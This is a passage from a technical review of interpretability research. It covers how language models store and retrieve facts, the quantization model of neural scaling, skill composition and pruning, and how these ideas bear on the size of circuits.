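A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when the question is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this by teaching the wording and the facts separately. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals. One copy was trained only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other was also trained on four more forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

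The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals. Only the first of these eight forms appeared in training.

| Request | Copy trained on statements | Copy trained earlier on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
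| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

When the researchers taught capitals together with currencies, populations, founders and birth years, the result for capitals was almost the same. The first copy scored 0.98 on statements. On the list form ("- Capital of X:"), it scored 0.002 and the second copy scored 0.97.

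Both copies learned the new facts in the same way, so the difference must come from the earlier training. That training didn't need to contain true facts, or even capitals. When Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital in the first stage, the average score on the two "Capital of X:" forms was still 0.68, compared with 0.01 after statements alone. When they used currencies instead, it was 0.94. The model can therefore learn part of the recall process before it learns the facts it will recall. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts did not improve its score on the list form.

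The missing part of the route seems to affect the internal state just before the answer. On list prompts, Jang and colleagues replaced this state in the first copy with the state from a statement prompt, and the copy's score rose from 0 to 0.96. A state from a prompt about a different fact also helped, so this swap is less likely than Naganna and colleagues' to have only carried over the finished answer. Adding one fixed direction to the state instead raised the score to 0.92, and a direction derived from birth years worked almost as well on capitals.

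The researchers also made the same change to this state while the model learned the new facts as statements. This raised its later score on "The capital of X:" from 2% to 94%, with no intervention during the test.

The second copy's route is still far from general. The copy did badly on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the earlier training forms. The last few words of the prompt matter most. In the first copy, replacing the colon in the list form with "is" raised the score from 0.002 to 0.81, while adding 30 unrelated tokens before the request did not change which forms worked.

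These small models learned invented facts in one wording. Ordinary models are trained on well-known facts in many wordings, so they should fail like this less often. The experiment also measured answers, not the size of a circuit. But it shows how a transfer test can mislead. If a circuit for statements fails on list prompts, it may only be missing a few parts near the output, even though the model finds and stores the fact in the same way for both kinds of prompt.

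### What is shared and what multiplies

Different kinds of variety add to different parts of the circuit.

| What varies | Effect on the route | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | May need parts that lead from a new ending to the same state | None |
| Subject | Probably little | A new entry for every fact |
| Relation | Some new heads, some shared ones, in the same general order | A new entry for every subject |
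| Direction of the question | Probably a different route | Probably separate entries |

The last row concerns a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is because the route runs from facts gathered at A to the answer B, and training it doesn't build a route from B to A. They describe their evidence as indirect.

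The table grows fastest when subjects and relations vary together. With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, it has up to 100,000 entries, while the route may need only a few heads for each relation. A compact circuit for factual recall is therefore plausible if it includes only the route, or if researchers count each MLP block as one part regardless of what it stores. If they count the neurons or weights that hold the answers, the circuit should grow with the number of facts. We would also expect this growth if each fact is a separate unit of learning.

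Researchers could test this by keeping the relation and wording fixed and finding the smallest faithful circuit for 10, 100 and 1,000 subjects. If the division into route and table is right, the number of attention heads in the circuit should level off early, while the number of MLP neurons at the subject's last token should keep rising. The heads that Geva and colleagues found to contain subject–answer pairs could complicate the result, because the circuit might also need more of them as subjects are added.

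## What does the theory that skills come in discrete units predict?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that everything a language model learns comes in discrete units, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. Facts are plausible units because a model can know one and not another. If each quantum has its own circuit, a behaviour that depends on many quanta can't have a very compact circuit.

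The theory began as an explanation of scaling laws. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. As models get more parameters or training data, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, so each doubling removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear abruptly in larger models.

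### From frequencies to a scaling law

They make three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many quanta, and a model's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model learns more of the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

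If k is a quantum's place on the list, the share of predictions that use it is

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

The exponent a sets how quickly the frequencies fall. With a = 0.4, the tenth quantum is about 25 times rarer than the first. The zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction uses one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from H to L. A model that has learned the n most common quanta then has an average loss of

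loss = L + (H − L) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ L + (H − L) × n^−a / (a × ζ(a+1))

The second step replaces the sum with an integral. The part of the loss above L is then proportional to n^−a, a power law. With a = 0.4, doubling the number of learned quanta reduces that part of the loss by about 24%.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss above L falls as N^−a. If a model needs to see a minimum number of examples of each quantum, the loss above L falls more slowly with the amount of training data D, as D^−(a/(a+1)). Michaud and colleagues compared this predicted relationship between the two exponents with published scaling results, but the results were too messy to support or contradict it.

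### Sudden gains behind a smooth curve

They first tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit selects three particular task bits, and the network must output whether an odd number of them are 1. Learning which three bits one subtask uses doesn't help with another, so each subtask is a separate quantum by design. The subtasks' frequencies follow the formula above with a = 0.4, which makes the most common one about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

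On each subtask, the loss plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, so the average loss fell smoothly. Networks also solved more subtasks when they were larger or had more training data, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss again followed a power law.

The measured exponents matched the theory less well. The theory predicted that loss would fall with the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because the extra time needed to learn rare subtasks was shorter than expected. The experiment shows that discrete learning can produce a smooth scaling law when the data has this structure, but it doesn't show whether ordinary text has it.

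### How many quanta would a circuit have to include?

The formula also gives a prediction for circuits. The calculation below is not in Michaud and colleagues' paper, and it takes their assumptions at face value. A circuit that contains the n most common quanta leaves out a share of uses equal to

uncovered share ≈ n^−a / (a × ζ(a+1))

| Share of uses covered | Quanta needed if a = 0.4 | Quanta needed if a = 0.083 |
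|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 180 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 99% | 58,000 | 7 × 10^23 |

The first exponent is built into the parity task. Michaud and colleagues measured the second by comparing the average loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. They fitted it to six models and left out the largest, which didn't follow the trend.

With the second exponent, covering 90% of uses would take about 100 times as many quanta as the largest of these models has parameters. The model can't have learned that many, and a circuit only has to reproduce what the model does. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantum takes 1,000 parameters. A model with 6.4 billion parameters then has room for 6.4 million quanta, which cover 74% of uses. The 310,000 most common quanta, only 5% of the total, would cover 90% of those uses, but that is still far too many for researchers to examine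 one by one.

These numbers describe all the text a model is trained on, not one task. A few quanta might account for nearly every use of IOI or subject–verb agreement, in which case a compact circuit would exist however long the full list of quanta is. The theory doesn't predict how the quanta for a single task are distributed.

A broad task could also have a long tail of rarely used quanta. If it used every thousandth quantum on the list, the frequencies of its quanta would follow the same power law, because (1000j)^−(a+1) is proportional to j^−(a+1). Factual recall is a likely example, since each fact needs its own entry and most subjects rarely appear in text. Addition may have a shorter tail, because each rule that Nikankin and colleagues found applies to many sums.

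In a task with a long tail, circuit size would depend heavily on the target for faithfulness. Reducing the uncovered share by a factor of ten takes 10^(1/a) times as many quanta, or about 316 times as many if a = 0.4. Researchers would also tend to miss the tail. With the same exponent, the 180th quantum appears on about one prompt in 4,500, so a search on 1,000 prompts would usually contain no example of it. The circuit could then look compact and faithful because the test prompts also contain few rare cases.

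These figures describe quanta, not edges, so none of them gives a circuit's size directly. If two quanta shared an attention head that finds the subject of a sentence, for example, the number of edges would grow more slowly than the number of quanta.

### Prompts that use more than one quantum

The derivation assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. To see which kind is more common in real text, they plotted the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but fell at several sizes on most, which suggests most predictions are polygenic.

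If we accept the theory, gradual improvement could mean that many quanta each help a little, but it could also mean that there are no discrete quanta. Some of the sharp drops could be noise, because the comparison used only one training run for each model size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most predictions combine many hidden steps.

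The language models' losses were also distributed differently from those in the parity task, where a network has either solved a subtask or not. Losses near zero were the most common, but there was no second peak for tokens that the model had yet to learn. Most of the average loss came from tokens with much higher losses.

If most predictions are polygenic, a circuit traced on one prompt is a combination of several smaller circuits. Even fifty quanta, taken five at a time, give more than two million combinations. So a model needn't have an unlimited number of mechanisms just because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways, as Wu and colleagues point out, or because researchers find a different circuit on every prompt.

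But polygenic prompts are also harder to cover completely. Suppose each prompt uses ten quanta, drawn independently with a = 0.4. The 180 quanta that cover 90% of uses include all ten on only about 35% of prompts. A circuit would need about 52,000 quanta to include all ten on 90% of prompts. Leaving one out might cause only a small loss, so we would expect many prompts to give intermediate faithfulness scores, like those in Rai and colleagues' transfer tests, rather than clear successes or failures.

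Some circuits already look polygenic. Chughtai and colleagues found that when a model recalls a fact, the correct answer gets the highest logit because several kinds of component each add to it. Nikankin and colleagues found that several loose rules together pick out the answer to a sum. However, the theory doesn't specify whether each rule is a quantum or the whole set is one.

### Searching for quanta with gradients

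Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta in a real model. They reasoned that if a model uses the same parts to predict two tokens, small changes to its parameters should affect its loss on both similarly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, leaving out many that it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters in the attention and MLP layers, then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions.

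Not all of the groups made sense, but many did. One, for example, consisted of different numbers that each continued a sequence. Most groups contained a single predicted token, usually in contexts where it was the right prediction for the same reason. The method assigns each token to one group, so it treats every token as monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. Rai and colleagues' DCD-Cluster has the same limit because it places each prompt in one group.

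The theory predicts how quickly the sizes of these groups should fall with rank. A scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that a quantum's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.083, so a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

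This is a weak test, though. On the parity task, where the true slope was known to be −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. That error is larger than the difference between the measurement and the prediction for Pythia. And because a is the size of the slope minus 1, a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated number of quanta. A slope of −1.24 gives a = 0.24, and covering 90% of uses would take about 8,400 quanta instead of 6 × 10^11.

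A newer method supports the idea that tokens form meaningful groups. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by how components of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model respond when a token becomes more common in the data. They found 510 interpretable groups, covering patterns in grammar, code and mathematics, and half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders. However, the groups may not be discrete, because a clustering method can also divide a continuous range of behaviour into meaningful pieces.

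### Skills that build on other skills

The original model treats quanta as independent, so the order in which a network learns them depends only on how useful they are. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested what happens when one skill builds on others. They gave networks four simple parity subtasks, each using a different set of four bits, and a combined subtask that used all sixteen.

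When the training data contained all five subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined subtask within 2 billion examples. When it contained only that subtask, none of the 40 did, even though they saw five times as many examples of it. A network can apparently learn the four simple parities first and then combine their results, which is much easier than finding a rule for sixteen bits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer also benefited from the broader data, so reusing results from an earlier layer can't be the whole explanation.

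If language models also build harder skills from simpler ones, that could explain some of the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found. A circuit would also grow more slowly as researchers add variants.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the theory by making the difficulty of learning a quantum depend on what the model already knows. In this version, the time a model takes to learn a quantum is proportional to that difficulty divided by how often the quantum is needed in the data. Performance on a task that needs two quanta should improve in two steps, and it did on one of the paper's combined parity tasks.

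They also found that the training data can change whether networks reuse a skill. In one experiment, each harder subtask was defined in terms of a simpler one. When the harder subtasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, networks learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the harder ones first, which suggests that the networks found a direct way to solve them without the simpler ones. Two models could therefore solve the same tasks, one with shared circuits and the other with separate circuits. Minniti and colleagues also recovered candidate quanta from a small transformer that writes numbers as words, but they have not tested the theory on natural language.

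Some evidence suggests a similar order in ordinary language models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple and combined tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combined task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires the "-ing" form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. Tasks also passed a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.81.

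The agreement was much weaker when they instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy. Their results support a common order of learning but don't show that the combined tasks reuse the simpler tasks' circuits, or that models learn either kind of task in one step.

### Can a skill be cut out of a network?

If each quantum occupied its own neurons, researchers could keep the neurons for one skill and delete the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated combined parity tasks. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one task, stopping when a little extra training could no longer restore performance on that task. In many networks, a little training also restored some ability on the other task. The two tasks were more mixed together in some networks than in others.

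They could separate the tasks by first training the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons' weights towards zero. They could then remove more neurons, and the unwanted task no longer came back. The result was a compact network for one skill, but the extra training had partly created it, so it was not a circuit already in the original network.

In tests on more natural data, pruning and retraining a large network on images of handwritten even digits produced accurate networks that were smaller than those produced by training a small network from scratch or training it to imitate the large one. For Python code, pruning and retraining Llama-3.2-1B also needed less data than these alternatives to reach a given loss at a given size. But after moderate retraining, removing randomly chosen parts worked about as well as removing the parts with the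 lowest attribution scores for Python.

This suggests that the model doesn't have separate sets of neurons for Python and for everything else. That seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of MLP neurons are fairly specific to their tasks. However, Li and Subramani measured the damage immediately after ablation, while retraining lets a network rebuild what it has lost. Python code is also far broader than any of their tasks, so almost any neuron might help with some of it. Finally, the pruning method was simple, and a better one might find a separation it missed.

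Quanta could still be discrete computations even if they are spread across shared neurons. Circuits made of whole neurons would then overlap heavily between quanta, and ablating one quantum's neurons would damage others.

### Sudden drops without sudden learning

Skills may also compete while a network learns them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and it improved quickly only once the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect. Using a simplified model, they attribute the effect to optimisers that adjust the size of each parameter's update. The common task determines nearly all the updates until the network has learned it, and then the rarer task does.

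A sudden improvement may therefore show when training began to improve a skill, without showing that the skill is indivisible. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks. In six, learning had two clear phases, a long period of little improvement followed by a rapid fall in loss. In binary addition, a simple classifier could already read carried digits from the model's internal states during the slow phase. Removing this information from a trained 16-bit model raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

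The models were thus learning parts of the computation before those parts improved their answers. We would count one quantum from the loss but several from the internal states. Some of these early features also faded after the loss fell, which may mean the models switched to other representations.

### Other routes to the same scaling law

A power law in the loss doesn't require discrete skills. In the simplified model from *Physics of Skill Learning*, skills are overlapping directions in the space of parameters, and each can improve by any amount. When a skill's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.34, close to the value reported for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The quanta model predicts no improvement with size for those frequencies, which correspond to a = 0.

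Another explanation relies on superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), strong superposition gives a loss close to a power law whatever the features' frequencies are. Under weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from features the model doesn't represent, so it follows a power law if the frequencies do. The weak case closely resembles the quanta model.

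A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that a mechanism isn't necessarily the cause of a scaling law just because it predicts the right exponent. This applies to quanta too, and it makes the column for a = 0.083 in the coverage table less reliable. That column assumes that the Pythia models' loss falls only because larger models learn more quanta. If interference causes some of the fall, we can't infer the quanta's frequencies from the loss, and the true number needed could be much smaller or larger.

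Researchers still find the model useful. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why a more expressive kind of language model might train more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for limited data. But both papers assume that skills are discrete.

### Which circuit findings would test the theory?

Grouping whole circuits by similarity can't settle whether skills come in discrete units, or quanta. If each prompt used one quantum, circuits for different quanta should form groups with clear gaps between them, like the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small. The number of groups then shouldn't depend much on the similarity threshold, but for addition in Gemma-2-2B it does. This is evidence against one quantum per prompt but not against quanta in general, because prompts that use overlapping sets of quanta would also have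 circuits with every degree of similarity.

A better test would be to look for groups of edges. If quanta are discrete modules, the edges of one module should appear together in some single-prompt circuits and be absent together from others. Restoring a missing module to a circuit should raise faithfulness sharply on the prompts that use it, and restoring half of it should have little effect. Evidence against the theory would be edges that appeared independently of each other and each raised faithfulness slightly when restored. Researchers would first have to account for redundancy and search noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for what seems to be one copying rule.

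Measuring how a circuit grows as prompts are added could test the assumption that the frequencies of a task's quanta follow a power law. If they do, the number of quanta that appear in a sample of D prompts should grow roughly as D^(1/(a+1)). With a = 0.4, ten times as many prompts would contain about five times as many quanta. The prompts would have to come from ordinary text, because a dataset with equal numbers of each variant hides the natural frequencies. If circuit size levelled off early at a fixed level of faithfulness, even on rare prompts, the task would have no long tail. The test could not show that skills are discrete, because a circuit could also grow steadily if skills were continuous.

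The theory can also be tested during training. It assumes that larger or longer-trained models add quanta to those they already have, so the parts of a quantum's circuit should appear at about the same time and remain in use. Yao and colleagues' results on agreement don't fit this prediction well. Pythia-1B learned the behaviour early in training and kept it, but later came to rely on far fewer subject neurons and a different attention head. This suggests that if agreement is a quantum, it isn't a fixed set of parts.
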